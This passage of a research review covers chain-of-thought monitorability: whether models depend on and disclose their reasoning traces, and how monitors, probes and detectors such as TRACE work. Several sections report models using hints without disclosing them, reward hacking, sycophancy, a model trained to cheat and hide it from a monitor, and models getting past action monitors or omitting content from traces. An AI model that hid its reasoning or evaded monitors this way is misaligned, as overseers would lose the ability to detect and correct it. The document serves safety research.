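But most of these traces were short. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trace length correlated with causal importance at 0.70 and with sufficiency at 0.59. In a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, the trace ended up as the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's template. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that traces also shrank on tasks without checkable answers, falling to about 10 tokens during training and never recovering.

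In this study, answers usually depended more on longer traces, and when reinforcement learning left the trace unused, the trace also tended to stay short. This correlation doesn't show that added length made the answers more dependent, because a task that requires intermediate steps will produce both long traces and answers that depend on them. The experiments also limited reasoning to 1,024 tokens, so they can't show what happens when traces grow to many thousands.

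### Tasks that need the trace and tasks that don't

Judging the quality of a photograph is a task where a model can easily bypass its trace, because it can look at the picture. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded ratings close to those of human judges. They then replaced each trace with one the same model had written about a different image, or with filler of the same length. The figures below are rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

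| Model | Own trace | Trace for another image | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

A trace about the wrong image ruined the untrained models' ratings but did much less harm after training, especially to the smaller model. Li and colleagues conclude that scoring came to depend less on the trace. But even the untrained models rated images at least as well with filler as with their own traces, so they had never needed the content. Training instead reduced how much a misleading trace could distort their ratings.

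The traces became more useful. When the untrained 7B model was given the trained model's traces, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. Reinforcement learning can thus improve the information in a trace while making the model that produced it depend less on that information.

At the other extreme are tasks that models can't do in their heads. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four lettered boxes through a series of swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. Without written steps, every capable model was at chance once there were four or more swaps. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the later steps and the answer followed from it. On problems where the model's own steps up to that point had been right, they did so this often:

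| Qwen3 model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 93% | 91% |
| 8B | 93% | 94% |
| 14B | 97% | almost 100% |

Post-training barely changed how much the models' answers depended on their traces. There was little room for an increase, though, and post-training includes more than reinforcement learning. Xin also switched off the models' thinking mode and gave them worked examples of the exact format. The result is still evidence against any general claim that post-training teaches models to ignore what they write.

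Most tasks lie between these extremes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted a step in traces by Google's Gemma 2 9B, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong 4% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22% on general-knowledge questions and 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The model would probably have answered some of the hard tasks wrongly even without the corruption, so these figures may exaggerate the effect of difficulty.

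Jia and Mu also found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek followed the corrupted steps less often, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning. The comparison can't establish that, because DeepSeek trained this model to imitate R1's output and the other models came from different families. A model may also resist a planted error because it checks its trace carefully, as many of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested did.

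*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) made a closer comparison, between versions of the same model from different stages of training. It started each trace with a flawed argument for an answer that the model had not originally favoured. To pass, a model had to change its reasoning or its answer in response, and either keep the two consistent or explain why they differed.

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. When Xiaomi applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the rate stayed at about 59%. Across the 12 models in the main test, most failures came from inconsistency, such as accepting the flawed argument in the reasoning and then giving the right answer without explanation. These results are consistent with a weaker link between trace and answer, but they could also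 reflect models getting better at correcting errors without saying so.

### Dependence and disclosure

A trace can affect the answer without disclosing what influenced it. For example, the traces that Macar and colleagues transplanted steered a model towards a hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a trace. A trace is "necessary" if changing it changes the answer, and "complete" if the question has no further influence on the answer once the trace is given. A trace that leaves out a hint can be necessary but is not complete.

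Measurements by Jia and colleagues suggest that models that acknowledge hints more often don't always depend more on their traces. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54%. Yet preventing the answer from drawing on the trace affected Qwen3-8B less. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure of whether the trace is necessary is unreliable, but Qwen3-8B may really have depended less on its trace.

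In 2025, Anthropic measured how outcome-based training affects how often a model mentions hints in its trace. Its researchers expected training on harder tasks to make the model rely more on its trace and therefore mention hints more often. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, then tested it on multiple-choice questions with hints.

The rate at which the model disclosed the hints it used at first rose by 63% on general-knowledge questions and 41% on graduate-level science questions, relative to where it had started. With further training, it levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, so the model still left out most of the hints it used.

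Anthropic points out that these questions were not hard enough to require a trace, so the results may not carry over to tasks that require one. In tests of the finished Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it.

Training can also directly reward a model for using information it doesn't disclose. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a model hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded it for choosing those answers. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its traces.

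### Why early gains in disclosure vary

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined whether early gains like Anthropic's are a general effect of reinforcement learning. They trained two small reasoning models on mathematics, code, science or instruction following, and on mixtures of these. A second model then read the traces and judged whether a hint had influenced each answer. Its score was the share of influenced answers it correctly identified multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified.

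The gains depended on the training data:

| Training data | Change in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best result from the first 300 steps, so random variation alone would produce some apparent gain. But this effect can't easily explain the differences between kinds of data. Better performance on the tasks also did not reliably lead to a better score.

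Greater dependence on the trace doesn't seem to explain the gains either. Scores rose as the models' responses became more predictable and as both the trace and the answer attended more to the question. Scores tended to be lower where the answer attended more to the trace. However, attention is an imperfect measure of influence. When Xiong and colleagues altered the end of a trace and checked whether the answer followed, the larger model's results mostly rose and fell with its disclosure score. Dependence and disclosure may therefore be related, even if they are distinct.

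When the researchers trained the smaller model on the same mathematics problems with different length limits, raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average disclosure score from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. They suggest that longer responses encourage redundant reasoning that is harder to follow. This is only one model and one dataset, but it shows that letting traces grow can improve accuracy while making them less informative to a reader.

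### A few worked examples first

Yu and colleagues suspected that their model ignored its traces on some puzzles because it rarely produced useful working for reinforcement learning to reward. They chose eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model to imitate a small number of traces by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They left out the final answers, so that the model would learn a way of working and not the solutions. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as before:

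| Worked traces | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no worked traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Both scores kept rising during reinforcement learning, which suggests that rewarding correct answers can make a model depend more on its trace once it has a written method worth using. This matches the earlier account, in which a few examples teach the model a long method and reinforcement learning then makes it more common.

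The RFEval results suggest the opposite, since reinforcement learning after supervised training made those models less consistent. But the two studies measure different things, and a model could rely more on its own reasoning while becoming better at rejecting someone else's flawed argument.

### Rewarding dependence directly

Another remedy adds causal importance to the reward. Yu and colleagues calculated causal importance from ten cuts per trace and found that rewarding it raised both scores without lowering final accuracy. The traces also contained more concrete steps.

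A different team, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, got much worse results from the same reward. They trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Besides causal importance, they tried rewarding the model whenever cutting its trace changed the answer, or whenever inserting a mistake did. In each case they added the reward to the usual one for a correct answer:

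| Extra reward | Average tokens | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hints disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,331 | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| None | 1,890 | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Answer changes when cut | 350 | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| Causal importance | 316 | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Answer changes after a mistake | 754 | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Scrambled steps (CRoS) | 1,762 | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The two rewards based on cutting made traces short and uninformative. With causal importance in the reward, only 31% of steps were informative, compared with 52% under the ordinary reward, and 30% of traces explicitly derived the answer. The ten-prefix example shows how this can happen. The late-jump trace scores 0.26 whether the nine prefixes before the jump contain careful working or nothing useful, so a model can raise its score by delaying the answer until the end.

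Rewarding models for sensitivity to mistakes in their traces discouraged them from checking their work. If a model notices a planted error and fixes it, it keeps its original answer and loses the reward. The reward also penalizes checks that confirm an answer. The share of traces with signs of self-correction fell from 18% to 12%, and on a number game the share of steps that tried a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

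It is unclear why causal importance worked as a reward in one study and failed in the other. The models, puzzles and training settings all differed, and the CRoS paper tested it as a rival to its own method.

That method shuffles the steps of a trace without changing their content. It compares the answer's log-probability after the original trace with its average after two shuffled versions, and gives correct responses more reward the more shuffling lowers it. This removes the incentive to leave out information, and traces stayed nearly as long as under the ordinary reward.

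Order is an imperfect measure of dependence, though. To compute 17 × 24, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 in either order, so the answer could depend on both lines even if swapping them has little effect. The probabilities also come from a frozen copy of the model from before training, so they measure how much the order matters to that copy. The trained model may use the trace differently.

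The gain in accuracy is also less certain than it looks in the table. It was measured on 500 problems in total, and in a larger test with 2,500, CRoS scored 44.9% against 43.6% for the ordinary reward.

Yu, Chen and colleagues report that CRoS improved disclosure but also made the model more sycophantic than the ordinary reward did (21.8% compared with 13.9% across the four types of hint). The model trained with CRoS also declined unanswerable questions less often. They suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is more easily swayed by whatever gets into the trace.

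If the sycophancy rate is the rate at which models follow hints, the higher disclosure rate with CRoS may not mean fewer hidden influences. The model would follow a hint without disclosing it on about 14% of questions with CRoS (21.8% × 66%) and about 11% with the ordinary reward (13.9% × 81%). These estimates are rough because they multiply averages, but they show why a disclosure rate needs to be read alongside how often the model follows hints.

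Jia and colleagues change the training update rather than the reward. In one version, they block the answer's tokens from attending to the question while calculating the update, so it can't directly strengthen a shortcut from question to answer. The model still sees the full context when it writes its responses. In tests on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, methods of this kind made the use of hints and other shortcuts more visible in the traces. They also add no reward for withholding information or leaving errors uncorrected, the incentives that undermined the causality rewards.

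## What padding and filler mean for monitoring a model's reasoning

Developers use reasoning traces for oversight, so they want a model's use of hints and shortcuts to show up there. A monitor, usually another language model, reads what an AI agent writes and does, and flags anything that looks harmful. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from this record, such as whether it cheated on a test or what influenced its answer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term more broadly, to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from any available evidence.

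### The case for reading traces

The best-known argument for monitoring comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere. They argue that a trace might reveal misbehaviour because a model needs to write its reasoning down on hard tasks and often does so on easier ones too.

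According to the argument from necessity, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would see at least part of any plan for the most severe harms, such as the model secretly copying itself to another computer. Such harms probably take a lot of planning, and a transformer can fit only a limited number of dependent steps between one token and the next, so a long plan has to pass through the text at some point. People should be able to read that text because pretraining teaches the model to use words roughly as they do.

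Every step of this could fail. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and there will be more of them as people trust AI systems with more important tasks. A model could also write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, or start using words in ways people can't decode.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning has mixed effects on monitoring. Because it doesn't reward the trace directly, the trace can contain things that training would discourage in an answer. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flawed test. But this training doesn't reward readable traces either, and enough of it might make the trace drift away from ordinary English.

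The argument for monitoring is weaker if a model writes down its reasoning out of habit rather than need, because the model could stop. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of monitors' success so far depends on this habit.

Early evidence seemed to support the distinction. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that the known failures of monitoring came from tasks the model could do without a trace. In the few experiments where the model demonstrably needed its trace, monitoring was perfect or nearly so.

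### Text the answer doesn't need

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. The agent finds a file with the expected outputs and copies them into the program, which then passes without working properly. Its trace might contain any of these passages:

| | An observer learns something | An observer learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The result depends on it** | Working out how to make the program return the stored outputs | Dots whose positions the model uses to compute |
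| **The result doesn't depend on it** | "I'll use the stored outputs", written after the model has settled on this | A restatement of the user's request |

The top left passage is written computation, the case that the necessity argument describes.

The bottom left passage is padding by every test described so far, yet it may be the only sentence that reveals the cheating. Text that doesn't contribute to the answer can therefore still be valuable to an observer, so a score for causal importance can't replace a measurement of monitorability.

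Padding can also mislead readers. If the agent writes three paragraphs weighing an honest repair against using the stored outputs when its activations already favour the outputs, a reader will think it decided later and with more doubt than it did. A monitor that only has to block the action may work just as well, because the agent still acts only after it finishes writing. But someone predicting how the agent would behave next time could be badly wrong, because the trace makes a settled preference look uncertain.

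When a model does its working over filler tokens, none of that working appears in the text. Filler doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps a model can carry out, so a model can't easily use it to hide the long plans that the necessity argument is about. But it could use filler to hide shorter work, such as recalling several facts and comparing them.

### Omissions from a necessary trace

Bürger and colleagues tested whether a trace that the model needs also reveals what influenced the answer. In one task, a model chose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's laboratory values, medication and other details. The researchers removed one detail at a time from the prompt and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis.

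If $p_1$ is the share of correct diagnoses with the detail in the prompt and $p_0$ the share without it, then the detail must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct responses:

$$R=\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then *R* is 0.2, so sex contributed to at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. A second model reads the traces that led to correct diagnoses and measures the share that use the patient's sex. The monitorability score is that share divided by *R*, up to a maximum of 1. If 2% of these traces use the patient's sex, the score is 0.1.

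To exclude cases in which the model already had its answer, the researchers kept only those where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. Even then, traces by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost never cited the patient's sex, which had influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, or a field labelled "query on thyroxine", which had influenced at least 24%. On a second diagnostic task with 48 possible conditions, the traces also left out much of the influence of age and sex.

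Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine field must have gone through the trace, where it affected the working without appearing as a reason. The model could instead have done its laboratory calculations in the trace and taken the patient's sex into account separately, when answering. To test this, the researchers took traces written without the detail and found the point where the forced answer stopped changing. They then added the detail to the prompt but kept the existing trace and its activations fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

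These influences are small and harmless, and the model may never need to write a separate sentence about a slight bias spread over many steps. But it has to work on a plan for many steps in a row. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to succeed when a behaviour requires enough consecutive passes devoted mainly to it, and they think the successful 2025 experiments by Emmons and colleagues probably involved such behaviour. So the necessity argument may hold for elaborate schemes even though it fails for biases.

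Padding could also distort this score. A model that wrote in every trace that it had considered every detail would get a perfect score, because the method can't identify details that had no influence.

### What a length penalty removes

Because some padding informs an observer, training a model to write less can make it harder to monitor even when its answers stay just as good. Suppose the reward for a correct answer is 1 and each token costs a small amount λ. A sentence of *n* tokens that raises the chance of a correct answer by Δ is worth keeping only if

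$$\Delta>\lambda n$$

For a sentence that explains a decision the model has already made, Δ is zero, so any penalty favours dropping it. A reward for correctness alone would neither encourage nor discourage the sentence. In practice, training changes writing habits and can't target individual sentences this precisely, but the pressure to cut should be strongest on text that helps a reader without helping the model reach its answer.

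In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured such a loss in GPT-OSS 120B. They trained the model to shorten its reasoning, using a length penalty that took correctness into account. Another language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. An earlier paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), proposed these two properties as inexpensive substitutes for measuring monitorability directly. Anwar and colleagues combined the two ratings by taking the square root of their product, so a perfectly legible trace with a coverage of 1 scores only 2.

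| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The scores fell steadily but stayed high. The largest fall was on GPQA-Diamond, perhaps because the training used questions from the same collection. The scores measure how completely a trace explains an answer, so the loss to a monitor looking for misbehaviour could be larger or smaller. For example, a trace could leave out the sentence that disclosed a hint, and its coverage score would hardly change.

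Longer traces aren't necessarily easier to monitor, though. When Xiong and colleagues raised the length limit in training, the model became less likely to disclose hints. Both results make sense if a length penalty removes explanations that the answer doesn't need, while a generous limit allows repetition that buries them.

### Can a model choose what its trace shows?

Even a readable trace would be a poor basis for monitoring if the model could choose what to leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at this. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks that involved solving science, general-knowledge, coding and other problems while following instructions about how to write the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

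The share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the frontier models. The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

Larger models had somewhat better control, but control got worse as models reasoned longer or received more reinforcement learning. In one version of Olmo-3-7B trained on mathematics, the score fell more than tenfold during training.

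Trace length alone could produce some of this decline. If one violation counts as failure, a model that breaks the rule in 1% of its sentences will complete a 50-sentence trace without a violation 61% of the time, but a 500-sentence trace less than 1% of the time. A model whose traces grew tenfold in training would therefore appear to lose control over them even if it broke the rule at the same rate per sentence. This matters less for monitoring than it may seem, because a model may need to control only a few sentences to hide one fact.

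Eight months later, OpenAI described a less favourable trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning traces.

This result and the March one can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The tenfold fall occurred in a small model trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about style isn't rewarded. Training on more varied tasks, or on text by models that already follow such instructions, could teach a model to follow them. Differences in trace length could also push the scores in opposite directions. These explanations are untested, and the safest conclusion is that more reinforcement learning doesn't reliably reduce control.

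AISI's tests of recent models support the same conclusion as the November study. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that newer models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out unprompted.

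A model's ability to control what it writes is a bigger threat to monitoring padding than to monitoring written computation. The model can rewrite or omit a sentence without losing accuracy if its answer doesn't use that sentence. If the answer does use it, the model has to carry the same information another way, and it may fail to do so on a hard enough problem.

### What models can solve without writing

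How much monitors can rely on a model needing to write out its reasoning depends on its no-trace capability, meaning what it can solve without writing any. AISI measures this with mathematics problems, graded by an estimate of how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any reasoning, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only problems of up to about 6 minutes.

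*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports on this testing programme, says that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Part of the increase in no-trace capability seems to come from better pretraining. Developers judge a base model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. If the model gives the actual tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of a text the probabilities $P(x_t)$, its perplexity is

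$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t)\Big)$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a reasoning trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of a strong correlation. A correlation across finished models is weak evidence that lower perplexity causes better reasoning, because newer models tend to be better in many ways at once. A causal link is plausible, though, because a network that predicts mathematical text well has to do some of the mathematics before the text states it.

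Reasoning steps that one generation of a model needs to write out may be padding for the next, which could have answered correctly without them. As pretraining improves, monitoring can therefore come to depend on models writing out their reasoning by habit rather than because they need to, without any visible change in the traces.

A developer who wants to rely on monitoring needs to know where that line falls for dangerous tasks as well as for mathematics. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes such tests part of any safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would have to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe using only the reasoning it can do without writing a trace.

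### Opaque serial depth

Testing a finished model can miss abilities that the testers fail to draw out. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2026) presents a measure that depends only on how a developer builds and runs the model. The basic idea came from researchers at Google DeepMind.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person could read. Sheffield and colleagues define this precisely by representing the model as a circuit of simple gates, each of which takes two 32-bit numbers and produces one. They then mark the points where the computation passes through readable text and find the longest path that avoids those points.

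The difficult part is deciding what counts as readable. Their standard has three main requirements:

- Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The developer must not have added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or raw activations.
- The developer must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, for example as a code for its activations.

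In an ordinary transformer, depth is roughly proportional to the number of layers. Here is how it would change for a network with 40 layers under three designs:

| Design | Layers in sequence without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, with or without filler | 40 |
| Looped transformer that runs its middle 20 layers four times | 100 |
| Latent reasoning that feeds the last layer's activations back to the first, 1,000 passes in a row | 40,000 |

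The looped design reuses some layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more steps in sequence without being larger. The last design goes much further, because its activations carry results from one pass to the next without the model having to put them into words. The model could then make a long plan without writing any of it down, which would remove the main premise of the necessity argument.

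Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models, and expect that to continue if developers only scale up ordinary transformers. Since calculating depth doesn't require a trained model, a company could do it before deciding whether to train one.

The measure gives an upper bound on how long a chain of steps could go unwritten, but it doesn't measure how much a particular model writes. By design, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it, even if training makes the trace illegible or turns most of it into padding. It also doesn't capture filler or better pretraining, which may let a network do more useful work in the same number of layers.

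### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Depth became a public issue in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra. According to *Astra* (Reece, 2026), the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article, describes the fear that this was a step towards models with opaque reasoning.

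Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That allows some looping but rules out anything like the last row of the table. In a post that Reece quotes, Pachocki also wrote that monitoring traces was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" for reasons that don't depend on architecture. The November study supports this by identifying pretraining, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as causes, though it also found that some changes to architecture increase what models can do without a trace.

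*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines whether looping explains why Astra's traces are shorter than those of earlier models. Raschka thinks it probably doesn't, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces a Chinese translation of the article. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less text. In OpenAI's previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was hiding its reasoning.

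The comparison is fair up to a point, since trace length alone doesn't show whether a model has dropped padding or moved its working into its activations. But the second possibility is hard to dismiss, because Astra can solve 40-minute problems without writing anything and so doesn't need to write down its working for easier ones. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra that the model's traces are harder to monitor than before, although no evidence so far links this to looping.

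### Looking beneath the text

If traces become less informative, monitors can also look at a model's activations. Activation probes can sometimes detect a settled answer well before the text states it, which makes them useful for detecting performative reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these probes as the first layer of the system that monitors its internal agents. The next layers are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and further automated investigation, and people respond to what the system finds.

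A probe can find only what its designers trained it to find, and an intention spread over a long task is probably harder to detect than an answer the model has already settled on.

Monitoring only an agent's actions, and not its reasoning, has also become less reliable. In simulations where AISI researchers asked models to get past a monitor that saw only their actions, recent models were more successful than earlier ones.

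### Early answers as a warning sign

Forced answering can reveal a shortcut that the trace never mentions. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses it to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. In one example, a math problem's ID number revealed the answer, and the model used it but wrote a trace that looked like an ordinary solution.

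The paper's method, TRACE, assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. It forces an answer at several points in each trace and records how often that answer earns the reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
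| Honest solution | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Loophole | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Honest solution, then equally long padding | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

The model that uses the loophole can earn the reward after a small part of its trace, so its area is large. In the paper's tests on math tasks, TRACE improved detection by more than 65% over the strongest monitor that read the reasoning traces, a 72-billion-parameter model. On coding tasks, it improved detection by more than 30% over a 32-billion-parameter monitor.

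The last row shows why padding is a problem for this method. An honest model that keeps restating its answer scores much closer to the cheating model, although it did all of the work. An easy question would have the same effect. A score is therefore suspicious when it is high compared with the same model's scores on similar problems that have no loophole.

TRACE's signal should also weaken as models get better at solving problems without a trace. If a model can solve the intended problem before it writes anything, its curve for honest solutions starts near 1, and a shortcut would produce a similar curve. TRACE would then work best on problems that are still hard for the model, where the necessity argument is also strongest.

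### Training traces to inform

Anwar and colleagues take the more direct approach of training a model to write traces that help an observer predict its output. For each prompt, they sample several traces and outputs, then check how well each output fits its own trace compared with the other traces for that prompt. With *n* samples, the reward for trace $z_i$ and output $o_i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right]$$

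where *x* is the prompt, π the model's probability and $|o_i|$ the output's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because reading the trace would reveal nothing about which output came next.

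The training concentrates on the least informative traces by capping the reward for the most informative ones. It also penalises changes in how the model gets from a given trace to its output. Without that penalty, the model could raise its reward by developing a private code in which a harmless phrase means a particular action.

Restating the conclusion lowers a trace's causal importance score but not this reward, because a restated conclusion predicts the output very well. The method can therefore encourage text that isn't needed to reach the answer but is useful to an observer. The method is less useful when the model always gives the same output, since every trace then predicts it equally well. A trace can also predict an action without giving the real reason for it.

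Training the compressed version of GPT-OSS 120B this way recovered 56% of the average monitorability lost on GPQA-Diamond while preserving 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% and preserved 82% on MMLU-Pro, and recovered 24% and preserved 73% on AIME. Much of the text the length penalty removed was therefore of little use to a reader either, and a modest amount of well-chosen text restored a good part of the lost monitorability.

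A harder test started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Anwar and colleagues had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it from a monitor. Cheating here means passing the tests that the model could see but failing others that it couldn't:

| Model | Cheated | Solved properly | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
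| New reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, the share of all attempts in which the model cheated undetected fell from about 85% to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. At the old detection rate, the share would still have fallen to 26%. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. With the reward alone, the share of undetected cheating was even lower, about 5%, but there were many more false alarms, the model usually failed the task, and results varied widely between runs.

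The calculation also matters if models are getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, a possibility Mills (2026) raises in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The number of undetected harms depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor misses it, so better behaviour can outweigh weaker monitoring. But developers rely partly on monitoring to tell whether behaviour has improved. If a model's traces become less informative, a fall in detected incidents could mean either that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more.

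Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure monitorability throughout training, publish the results and consider them when deciding which model to release. They suggest that a developer might return to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training. OpenAI has said that it will report how well its models control their traces, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and continue to avoid training directly on the traces of its frontier models. Anwar and colleagues' method would relax that second rule, because it rewards traces for what they reveal. The method gives the model no feedback from a monitor, which should make it harder for the model to learn to fool one, but they acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee this.
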